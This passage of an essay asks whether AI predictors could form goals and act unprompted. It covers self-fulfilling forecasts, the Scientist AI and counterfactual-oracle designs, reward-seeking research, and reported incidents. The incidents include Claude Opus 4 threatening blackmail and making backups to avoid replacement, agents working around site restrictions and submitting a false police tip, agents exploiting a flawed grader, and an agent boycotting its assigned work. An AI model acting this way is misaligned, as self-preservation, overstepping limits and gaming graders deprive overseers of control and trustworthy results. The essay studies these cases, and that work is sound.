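Simulated users and one-off judgements also do not show what happens when an assistant interrupts the same person day after day. Oh and colleagues asked 30 people to respond to scenarios with a proactive assistant. Their trust fell sharply after the assistant had just once gone further than they wanted, even when the result was correct, and it did not always recover when the assistant went back to respecting their wishes. When language models rated trust in the researchers' simulations, their ratings mostly followed the quality of the work and hardly changed when the assistant overstepped.

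## Would training for correct answers create goals?

The assistants in those experiments looked for chances to speak because engineers had set them up to do so. An oracle might also acquire a goal that nobody gave it and use its answers to pursue that goal. Its knowledge alone could motivate it to act, or the training that made it accurate could have rewarded something besides accuracy.

### Does knowing what is right move a knower to act?

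David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves anyone to act. The Humean theory of motivation is that people act only when they have a desire as well as a belief. For example, a woman who believes a dam will fail at six runs uphill because she also wants to live. Someone who shared her belief but didn't care what happened to himself or anyone else would stay where he was.

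Philosophers often explain the difference between beliefs and desires with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists include butter but the basket holds margarine instead, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's. An all-knowing oracle has a complete and accurate set of beliefs, but adding facts to it will never turn those beliefs into desires.

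The rival view starts from moral judgement. If a man says sincerely that he ought to warn the town, we expect him to feel at least some pull to do it, and if he feels none we may doubt that he meant it. Many philosophers conclude that a moral judgement motivates whoever makes it. This is hard to combine with Hume's view, because these claims can't all be true:

- Moral judgements are beliefs.
- Moral judgements motivate by themselves.
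- Beliefs don't motivate by themselves.

Some philosophers think moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than beliefs. On this view, an oracle could know every fact, including what each resident would call wrong, without making any moral judgements. Others think moral judgements don't motivate by themselves, and point to people with severe depression, who may know what they ought to do but feel no urge to do it. An oracle could likewise know that someone should warn the town without being motivated to warn it.

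Only philosophers who reject Hume's claim that beliefs alone can't motivate action would expect the oracle's knowledge to motivate it. On their view, if there are moral truths, the oracle would know that someone should warn the town, and this would give it some motive to do so. It still wouldn't speak on its own initiative, because a system that computes nothing between questions can't act on a motive until someone asks it something. But if the manager asked for today's water level, the oracle might add that the dam will fail at six.

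It is also unclear whether this view applies to machines, because its supporters developed it to explain people. A system could output "someone ought to warn the town" as a correct prediction of what wise people would conclude, without judging anything itself.

Researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI, have made something close to Hume's view a design principle. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers can separate even deep understanding from any preference about how the world turns out. They say agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), and they propose to pursue intelligence while limiting the other two.

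If Hume was right, an oracle's desires would have to come from somewhere other than its knowledge, and training is the obvious candidate.

### When accuracy rewards influence

Suppose a banking supervisor asks an oracle every morning how likely a run on a certain bank is that day, and publishes the answer. A low forecast reassures depositors, while a high one leads them to withdraw their savings before others do. The oracle's penalty is the one used in pretraining, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what then happened.

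| Published forecast | Chance of a run once depositors have read it | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.08 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.10 |

The forecasts of 2%, 50% and 98% are all self-fulfilling and perfectly calibrated, so calibration doesn't determine which one the oracle should give. The average penalty is −0.02 ln 0.02 − 0.98 ln 0.98, or about 0.10, for both 2% and 98%, and ln 2, or about 0.69, for 50%. Training that scores the oracle on what happens next will therefore favour either extreme over the middle, and a forecast that usually leads to a quiet day will score no better than one that usually leads to a collapse.

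The forecast of 1% is wrong but scores even better. It calms depositors a little more, and the calmer outcome raises the oracle's score more than the error lowers it. Scoring a system on the effects of its answers can therefore reward it for giving an answer it knows to be false.

Over a longer period, the forecasts of 2% and 98% no longer tie, and the one that leads to the collapse scores better. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a system maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do well by making the world more predictable. Suppose the supervisor asks every day for 30 days and the bank stays shut after a run, so that later forecasts are certain and carry no penalty. An oracle that gives 2% each day receives a total penalty of about 2.2 on average, while one that gives 98% receives only about 0.10, because the bank almost certainly closes on the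 first day.

A system could also raise its score by influencing what people ask. Suppose half of its questions are sums, which it gets right 99.9% of the time, and half are forecasts, which it gets right 70% of the time. Its score is 85%. If unhelpful answers to the forecasts led people to ask for sums nine times out of ten, its score would rise to 97% without it learning anything. An all-knowing oracle could raise its score in the same way, because it would get every sum right but would still be uncertain about some future events, even with all the available evidence.

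### Why past data give no such reward

This incentive disappears if the training data are fixed. Let q be the true chance of a run and p the forecast. The average penalty is:

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

If the forecast can't affect q, the slope of the penalty as p changes is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). This is zero only when p equals q, so training pushes the forecast towards the truth and nowhere else. If depositors react to the forecast, q changes with p, and the slope has an extra term:

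(change in q per unit change in p) × ln((1 − p)/p)

The extra term is the reward for influence. Suppose that near 2%, q changes half as much as p. The term is then 0.5 × 3.9, or about 1.9. Because it is positive, the penalty keeps falling as the forecast drops below the truth. This is why a forecast of 1% has a lower penalty than 2% in the table. A model that learns from the bank failures of the 1930s never receives this reward, because nothing it outputs now can change how many depositors queued then.

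Feedback can also return less obviously, through the choice between trained models. Suppose engineers train two versions of a model on the same old records, let each advise a different supervisor for a year, and keep the one with the lower penalty. Neither version was trained to influence events, but the engineers' choice rewards influence, since they could end up keeping a version because it happened to provoke early runs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore rules out both rewarding versions for their performance after release and choosing between them on that basis. It allows engineers to add the year's events to a later dataset, but only as one more record for the next model to explain.

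A system trained on fixed data can still influence events. Even with a perfect model of the depositors, it has three calibrated forecasts to choose from, and its training doesn't determine which one it gives. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this choice to bring about outcomes it happened to favour, such as worlds that are easier to predict.

### Answers that nobody reads

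Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to train an oracle on new events without rewarding influence. In their counterfactual oracle, a machine seals the answer on a few randomly chosen occasions before anyone can read it, and the training program later scores the sealed answer against what happened. On all other occasions people read the answer, but it earns no score, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating them. The oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

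*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends similar questions, which ask how likely an event would be if someone deleted the answer immediately. Heitzig objects that such an answer doesn't describe the reader's situation, because anyone reading it knows it wasn't deleted. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20% if the supervisor publishes nothing. The oracle answers 20%, she publishes it, depositors relax, and the chance falls to 10%.

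The objection applies to bank runs but not to eclipses or mathematical proofs, because reading those answers doesn't affect whether they are true. Even with the bank, the supervisor may want to know the 20% figure while she decides whether to publish anything.

Heitzig's own proposal is that the oracle report a range of probabilities, using a rule its designers fix in advance. In simple cases, the oracle starts with the chance of a run with no forecast, calculates what the chance would become if the supervisor published that number, and repeats the calculation with each new number until the result stops changing. Here the number would fall from 20% to 10% and eventually to 2%, so the oracle would report a range from 2% to 20%. Heitzig proved that this range is self-consistent if a higher forecast never makes a run less likely and publishing a range never causes a reaction outside those that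 publishing the single numbers in it would cause.

The range depends heavily on the chance with no forecast. If that had been 60%, the same rule would have given a range from 60% to 98%. Heitzig also describes a variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast. In this example it would report 2% to 98%, which is even-handed but gives the supervisor almost no information. Somebody has to choose between the two rules, but they can do so openly and in advance, which leaves the oracle with no choice to make.

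### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed the most detailed design for a powerful predictor without goals, which they call Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains the motivation, which is that developers train current systems to imitate people and to bring about outcomes, and either kind of training could give a system goals that nobody intended.

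To avoid imitation, the design changes the form of the training data. Suppose a resident writes online, "We must stop them draining the reservoir." An ordinary language model learns to produce similar text, including the campaigning. Scientist AI's data would instead record that a resident wrote these words on a certain date. The predictor has to explain why the resident wrote them, perhaps because the water level is falling or because the resident owns a boat. It can therefore model the resident's goal as a fact about the resident without adopting that goal.

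The data present a claim as fact only if it comes from a direct measurement, a computation or a proof. The predictor also estimates how likely people's claims are to be true, so someone can ask whether the level is falling and get a probability, which may differ from what most residents would say. Moral claims are also recorded as claims, so "torture is wrong" goes into the data as something a particular person said. This avoids deciding whether moral claims can be true, but nothing guarantees that the system will arrive at the moral truth. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* lists requirements for converting raw text but doesn't provide a finished method.

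To avoid rewarding outcomes, the predictor learns only from fixed data. Bengio and his colleagues add several further safeguards:

- It keeps no memory between questions, so it can't store a plan and carry it on later.
- It rejects questions with impossible premises. The probability of X given a is P(X and a) / P(a), which is 0/0 if a is impossible, so any answer would fit and a hidden goal could determine which one it gave.
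- If several forecasts are self-fulfilling, ordinary code outside the predictor chooses between them by written rules that people can audit.
- Before releasing an answer, the same code asks the predictor whether giving it would make some specified harm much more likely than staying silent would, and withholds it if so.

None of these safeguards makes the system speak first, because the check for harm can block an answer but can't start one.

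A hidden goal could also arise by accident. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's worry that a theory could explain the data well and also contain a hidden agenda. The paper argues that the agenda would make the theory longer. Scientist AI halves a theory's initial probability for every extra bit of length, so an agenda of 10 bits would make the theory 1,024 times less likely.

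This defence is weak by itself. A theory recovers a factor of 1,024 by predicting the whole dataset only 10 bits better, a tiny improvement over trillions of words. The argument works only if hidden agendas don't improve prediction. Bengio and his colleagues expect them to make it worse, because plotting uses up limited computation, but they say the threat needs more research.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* takes a different approach, with a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

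chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

At each level of penalty, some share of the possible predictors is dangerous before training, and R is the largest such share. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 0.1%. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, with the predictor repeatedly underestimating danger in ways that fit together. The argument for a small C is that training on fixed data never rewards harm, so it could favour a dangerous predictor only by coincidence.

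The numbers in this example are invented, and the bound is reassuring only if the real ones are small. The main doubt concerns R. If a predictor had a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly approving each of 20 dangerous steps, and the errors were independent, the probability of it approving all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But a single learned rule, such as underestimating the harm in anything that extends the system's influence, could cause all 20 errors at once. According to the paper, harmful patterns of error are rare at every level of penalty, whatever produces them. That is plausible for predictors picked at random, but less obviously true of the structured ones that training tends to find.

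The safety case doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that people build around the predictor. It also covers only part of what the system knows. People can check reasoning that the predictor expresses in words, but some of its internal knowledge might never appear in words.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Unlike Scientist AI, most of today's leading assistants go through reinforcement learning, often with an automatic grader that marks answers right or wrong. This training rewards answers that the grader marks right, even when they are false. If the answer key is wrong for 1 question in 100, a model that always gives the true answer scores 99%, while a model that always predicts the key correctly scores 100%.

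*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to follow the grader. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model can earn high rewards without being reward-seeking, just as a child can learn good manners without thinking about praise.

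The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so Højmark and colleagues needed a case where the grader's preferences differed from everyone else's. They trained two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and papers, about 20 million tokens for each copy, rather than stating the grader's preference in a prompt, which a capable model might recognise as a test. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed graders preferred, the copies were following the grader.

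The documents had to describe both parties' preferences. When earlier versions described only one party's preference, models inferred that others shared it, so a model could adopt the grader's preferred style to please users. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

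They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run for capability only, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader more. When the documents set users, leaders and an invented European law against one another, with no grader involved, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

Another test forced the model to choose between finishing a task and keeping an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty thus multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version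 had broken the promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents mainly made it more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and o3 is now an old model. But they also cite Anthropic's work on the much newer Claude Fable 5. As training went on, that model showed more internal signs of reasoning about graders without mentioning them. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it received less reward.

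*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) helps to explain how training can spread a trait that it never directly rewards. The paper borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, s) / average w

Here s is how strongly an output shows the trait, w is how much training favours that output, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. Suppose half of a model's answers include an unrequested suggestion, which the grader does not reward. These answers are correct 80% of the time and the others 60% of the time, perhaps because looking for a suggestion makes the model reason more carefully. If each round of training favours answers in proportion to how often they are correct, the covariance is 0.05 and the average of w is 0.7. Dividing the covariance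 by the average gives 0.07, so the share of answers with suggestions rises from 50% to 57% in one round. If nothing else changes, the share reaches about 95% after ten rounds.

The paper's simplest experiment used a small simulated model with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on the quality of the action, but traits positively correlated with quality also became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer.

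This alone doesn't explain why reward-seeking would beat thousands of other useful habits. *Physics of RL* suggests that varied training could give it an advantage. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 rounds of training, divided equally among 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind is reinforced 10 times. Working out what the grader rewards can help with every kind, so it can be reinforced 1,000 times. In the paper's mathematical model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if the training was varied enough. The model is simplified, but the argument applies especially to an all-knowing oracle, because training it by reinforcement would require questions on every subject.

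The goal that such training creates may appear only in some situations. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model then cheated on other graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and refused to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it to. It did such harmful things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

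A goal of this kind changes how a system responds to tasks people give it. It motivates the system to start tasks by itself only if the system has learned that graders reward that too.

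## Have AI systems started to act or speak unprompted?

Since 2024, users, researchers and AI companies have reported many cases of AI systems speaking or acting when nobody had asked them to. The reports cover three kinds of behaviour:

- Untriggered output: a model produces something although no program called it.
- Output from an installed trigger: a clock or event that people set up starts the model, and nobody asks for anything at that moment.
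- Unrequested steps: a person starts a task, and the system does something along the way that nobody asked for.

A model computes nothing until a program calls it, so it is hard to see how it could produce output without a trigger. But during one task, a model could take an unrequested step and set up its own trigger for later runs that nobody wanted. One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 came close to this. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, the model believed it was already running on a machine outside the company, and it made backups to ensure its survival.

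To judge whether a model acted unprompted, one has to know what caused it to run and what its instructions were. The model's own account of either is unreliable.

### ChatGPT's question about high school

In September 2024, a Reddit user posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT opened a conversation by asking how the user's first week at high school had gone. When the user asked whether it had sent the first message, ChatGPT answered that it had, because it wanted to check in, as Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Says It’s Fixed Issue Where ChatGPT Appeared to Be Messaging Users*. Other users suspected the screenshot was fake.

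Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT is doing something strange, and it could change AI chatbots forever* (2024) reports OpenAI's explanation that some users' messages had not sent properly and reached the model blank. ChatGPT replied anyway, either with something generic or with something from its memory, the store of facts it keeps from earlier chats. The seemingly untriggered output was a response to an ordinary user message that happened to be empty, so the case belongs to none of the three kinds.

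A model can produce a lot of text from a minimal prompt that gives no topic. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models such prompts and collected 256,000 outputs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models mostly wrote about programming and mathematics, while Qwen models often produced multiple-choice questions. Many outputs eventually broke down into repeated phrases.

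ChatGPT's claim that it messaged first is no evidence that it did. It had access to a conversation that began with its own message, but not to any record of what had triggered that message. It could have given the same answer if a timer had triggered the message.

### Agents left without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a loop without giving them a task. Whenever a model finished a response, the software called it again with its history and a note it had written to itself. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

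All 18 agents found something to do. Seven built projects. For example, an agent running OpenAI's o3 designed an algorithm inspired by ant colonies, wrote a simulation it couldn't run, and found four bugs by working through the code. Four agents experimented on themselves. One, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its notes instead. The other seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session.

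Szeider calls this behaviour spontaneous, but his instructions described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose something to explore. The agents chose their subjects, but Szeider had already decided that they would explore something. The loop started every cycle, so the experiment shows output produced by a built-in trigger.

With less encouragement, agents did much less. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to the files of four imaginary public services, such as a hospital planning its staffing. The files contained problems an agent could fix, including gaps in the records and reviews awaiting a decision. Only the agent changed the files, so no outside event, such as a new email from a colleague, could explain what it did.

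In the open-ended runs, Kozachek and Srivastava used the instruction "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" or "You have no assigned task". They compared these with a request for a short summary of the files, and later added an instruction that pointed to the files without naming a task.

| Instruction | Runs in which the agent read the records | Runs in which it produced something or set itself a task |
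|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 97% | 19% |
| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing" (nine models) | 90% | 19% |
| Summarise the files | 50% | 86% |

In 80% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the 50-turn limit or ran out of time. Across all 2,400 runs, agents spent 84% of their turns exploring the files, and about a third of those turns rereading them. In 32% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. Agents rarely tested the limits of their environment, and when they did, they mostly just reasoned about functions they couldn't use.

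The two experiments' results differ partly because Szeider counted everything the agents wrote, including notes about themselves, while Kozachek and Srivastava looked for finished work or a self-chosen task. The experiments also used different models. Several of Kozachek and Srivastava's were small, and all are old by the standards of late 2026. When told to see what needed doing, the nine models in the table worked on one of the problems in only 3% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced an older model that was no longer available, did so in 87%. One model doesn't establish a trend, but the inactivity of the other nine is probably a poor guide to current systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still unreliable, since in 35% of its runs it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

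An agent may also keep going because of a programming mistake. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes scaffolds that lack an effective limit on turns, time or spending, so they keep calling the model after it should have finished. This persistence comes from a fault in the scaffold, though it can look like determination.

Other developers deliberately let the agent choose its tasks. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began when the software detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent then chose its own tasks from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, within rules that excluded payments, publishing and destructive changes. Like the proactive assistants that companies now sell, it had initiative because its developers had installed a trigger. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a similar aim of building agents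 that appear to choose their own goals while the software around them stays within fixed bounds.

### Whistleblowers at a simulated conference

The agents' behaviour in a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind is harder to explain by the trigger alone. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the researchers set 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work on 71 mathematical problems and told them not to cheat. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read every successful submission in a shared library. They could also report bugs or grievances to the organisers, though nobody was monitoring the reports.

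After about an hour, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library and through messages, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false solutions to the other 34 problems. Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents by what they did:

- 9 used the trick.
- 5 hesitated, then used it because they were losing to agents that cheated.
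- 24 refused and protested.
- 62 never found out about it.

The protesting agents warned others, filed bug reports and proposed repairs. One announced on the public board that the conference was a sham. Another demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. A third wrote in its journal that it would prove nothing more until the organisers restored integrity.

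The agents' task was to prove theorems, and nobody had asked them to police each other. But the organisers had forbidden cheating and provided a way to complain, so filing a bug report did not depart far from the instructions. The boycott departed further, because the agent stopped doing its assigned work.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 24 protested and 14 used it, although they all ran Gemini 3.1 Pro under the same ban. Their behavior therefore depended at least partly on what they had seen. Some had watched the grader accept false proofs and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. The agents also read one another's messages, so an early protest could have inspired later ones. This makes the 63% protest rate an unreliable estimate of the model's tendency to blow the whistle, since for this purpose the experiment is closer to one trial than to 38.

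In a test, Claude Opus 4 contacted regulators and a newsroom after finding evidence of faked drug trials. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model often behaved this way when it had access to a command line and an instruction like "take initiative". Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, said this was not possible in normal use. The test showed that the model was disposed to act boldly when people invited it to.

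### Claude on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in and submitted the form for tips, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page.

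The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic had by then stopped the automated test responsible and added a check for future ones.

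The false tip was only barely an unrequested step. Nobody had asked Claude to give the police false information, but Anthropic had asked it to invent tasks and perform them.

Most of the other cases had a different cause, which Anthropic calls "persistence". Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two cases in which Claude obtained public data that normally costs money. Some cases look more like confusion. In one, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

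AI agents have also written messages that nobody requested. Clark describes about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task was to look things up on the web, and they were not supposed to be able to write there. They used the wiki to ask each other for answers and pool their results, mainly to succeed at their task.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, states that language models "are already taking initiative". Its examples are a model that left its test environment to repair a broken test and another that got a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep machines out. These models took initiative in a limited sense, since nobody asked for those steps, but a person's task kept each model running and supplied its aim. The page adds that longer tasks will require more initiative,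 but such tasks mostly require more autonomy.

Unrequested steps matter more to the question about oracles when the task doesn't explain them. Earlier in 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises, but Anthropic found that they were trying to solve the assigned exercises throughout. By contrast, a set of Anthropic case studies describes models that acted against a user's instructions on a motivation of their own, for example by protecting another model or trying to steer a human co-worker. A system might carry such a motivation into its next task, whereas one that goes too far in pursuit of its task will stop when the task is over.

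### Does the February 2026 statement still hold?

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues conceded that language models do not form independent goals or act unprompted. Models by themselves still do not act unprompted, since in every case with a known cause, a program first called the model. But the systems that people use now do. A dot that researches its user's affairs on a timer starts work without a request, as GenericAgent did when its user went away. Chen and colleagues allowed for exceptions, but such systems are now ordinary products.

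The part about goals is less clear. Szeider's o3 agent set itself the goal of building a knowledge base, but only after being told to choose something. The agent that boycotted the conference put honest competition above its assigned work, though its instructions had also demanded honesty. Anthropic's case studies are stronger evidence against the statement, if the model was acting on its own motivation and not playing a role.

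### Imitation or a disposition formed by reward?

A model trained on thousands of stories about whistleblowers and rebellious machines may act like the characters in them when its situation resembles those stories. In the Daily Nous discussion of the *Nature* comment, a commenter writing as "Not so fast" argued that a chatbot that declares its love or begs for freedom has produced text that looks like other text of that sort, and has not changed its goals. Alternatively, training may have rewarded some behaviour, such as finishing tasks whatever the consequences, and the model now tends to do it in general.

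Training produces both tendencies. Imitation depends on whether a situation resembles the training text. A disposition formed by reward should also appear in situations that nobody has written about, because it depends more on what the behaviour achieves. If imitation explains most of the reports, they are weak evidence about an oracle that learned its facts in some other way. But any oracle trained by reinforcement learning might develop similar habits if reward explains them.

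The false tip looks like imitation. Claude mentioned someone "matching the description", though the page hadn't described a suspect, and asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields blank. These are stock phrases from witness statements, and a system trying to mislead detectives would probably have made them fit the case. Anthropic also thinks Claude was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

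Imitation may also explain how Claude Opus 4 behaved in its best-known test. The model read fictional emails suggesting that a newer model might replace it, and in 84% of runs it threatened to leak an engineer's private information. Anthropic later concluded that the behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to survive, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company said newer models no longer make such threats.

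Persistence fits an explanation based on reward better than one based on imitating stories. Few stories are about a program that gets around a restriction to finish a dull piece of data collection, but reinforcement learning routinely rewards finishing tasks. Anthropic also edited the record of one of the security incidents to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely and attacked anyway. If it had only been playing a part in an exercise, it should have become less willing to attack as the situation came to look real. However, this was a single record, and it still contained the original instructions to attack.

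Differences between models are also hard to explain by imitation alone. All three of Szeider's GPT-5 agents built projects and all three Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote philosophy, although the two companies probably trained their models on much of the same public text. Later training more likely caused the difference, but it also includes examples for the model to copy, so it could have changed which texts the model imitates. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for what his agents did.

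AI systems may sometimes misbehave both because they are playing a role and because they are pursuing a goal. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, placed Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them reasons to sabotage their work. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. The study attributes many of these cases to an "overeagerness" that made the models role-play and pursue goals excessively.

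Behaviour alone may never show which explanation is right. Suppose Paglieri and colleagues repeated their experiment, but the organisers answered the first complaint and cancelled the false proofs. If the protesters then went back to work, they might have wanted a fair contest, or they might have been imitating a whistleblower, who would also go back to work once the problem was fixed.

Researchers could learn more by changing the training. They could train one copy of a model without any stories about whistleblowers and another without reinforcement learning, then compare both with the original. If the original protested in 24% of independent runs, the copy without the stories in 3% and the copy without reinforcement learning in 23%, imitation would explain most of the behaviour. If the two copies' figures were swapped, reward would be the better explanation, unless the copy without reinforcement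 learning had become too poor an agent to notice the cheating or write a complaint. The researchers could check by pointing out the cheating and asking each copy to report it. A copy that does this well when asked, but never unprompted, is able to report cheating but not disposed to.

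## Which capabilities separate answering from autonomous action?

A trigger is enough to start a system, but to finish a long job without help, the system also has to get one step after another right, repair its mistakes, remember what it has done, learn from the results, keep to its goal, and judge when to stop or ask. Some of these abilities are part of the usual definition of an agent. In the 2020 edition of their textbook, which Kolt (2026) quotes in *Superintelligence and Law*, Russell and Norvig expect an agent to persist over a long period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals.

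### Getting every step right

Suppose a job has n steps, each step goes right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the job. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

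The last column gives the n at which pⁿ is one half. It equals ln 0.5 / ln p, or roughly 0.69 divided by the chance of a mistake, so a system that makes a tenth as many mistakes can handle jobs ten times as long. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds about one correct answer on a 100-question quiz, which hardly anyone would notice, but it raises the chance of completing a 1,000-step job from almost zero to more than one in three.

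### Repairing mistakes

Most mistakes don't ruin a job at once. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of its steps then do lasting damage, so its chance of finishing 100 steps is 90%, compared with 37% if it repaired none. If it caught every mistake and could always redo the step, it would always finish, and 100 steps would take about 101 attempts on average.

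Programming suits this approach because an automatic test can show within seconds whether code works, and the agent can delete whatever failed. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gives the early example of AlphaCode, a program for coding contests. Its success rate rose from near zero without retries to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Kapoor and colleagues also had a model attempt 164 short programming problems, retrying with slightly more randomness each time its code failed the example tests. This simple method did about as well as the best of the elaborate agents, one of which cost over 50 times as much.

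The reservoir manager has no such test. She may discover only in August that she released too much water in May, and by then she can't get it back. Ballerano (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?*, adds that on a long project one error can spoil later decisions before anyone notices it. A researcher could measure recovery from errors directly by planting mistakes in an agent's work and counting how many it finds and repairs.

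### How long a task can models finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, combines these abilities in one number. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first estimates how long a human expert would take over each task, then runs the model on the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve, which one can write as:

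P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The horizon is measured in human working time, so a model with a four-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for four hours.

Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon a great deal. METR's figures put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80% (quoted in tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two points make β about 0.8. Extrapolating the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, though that is too far from the data to be trustworthy.

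The leading models' horizons have grown very quickly. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

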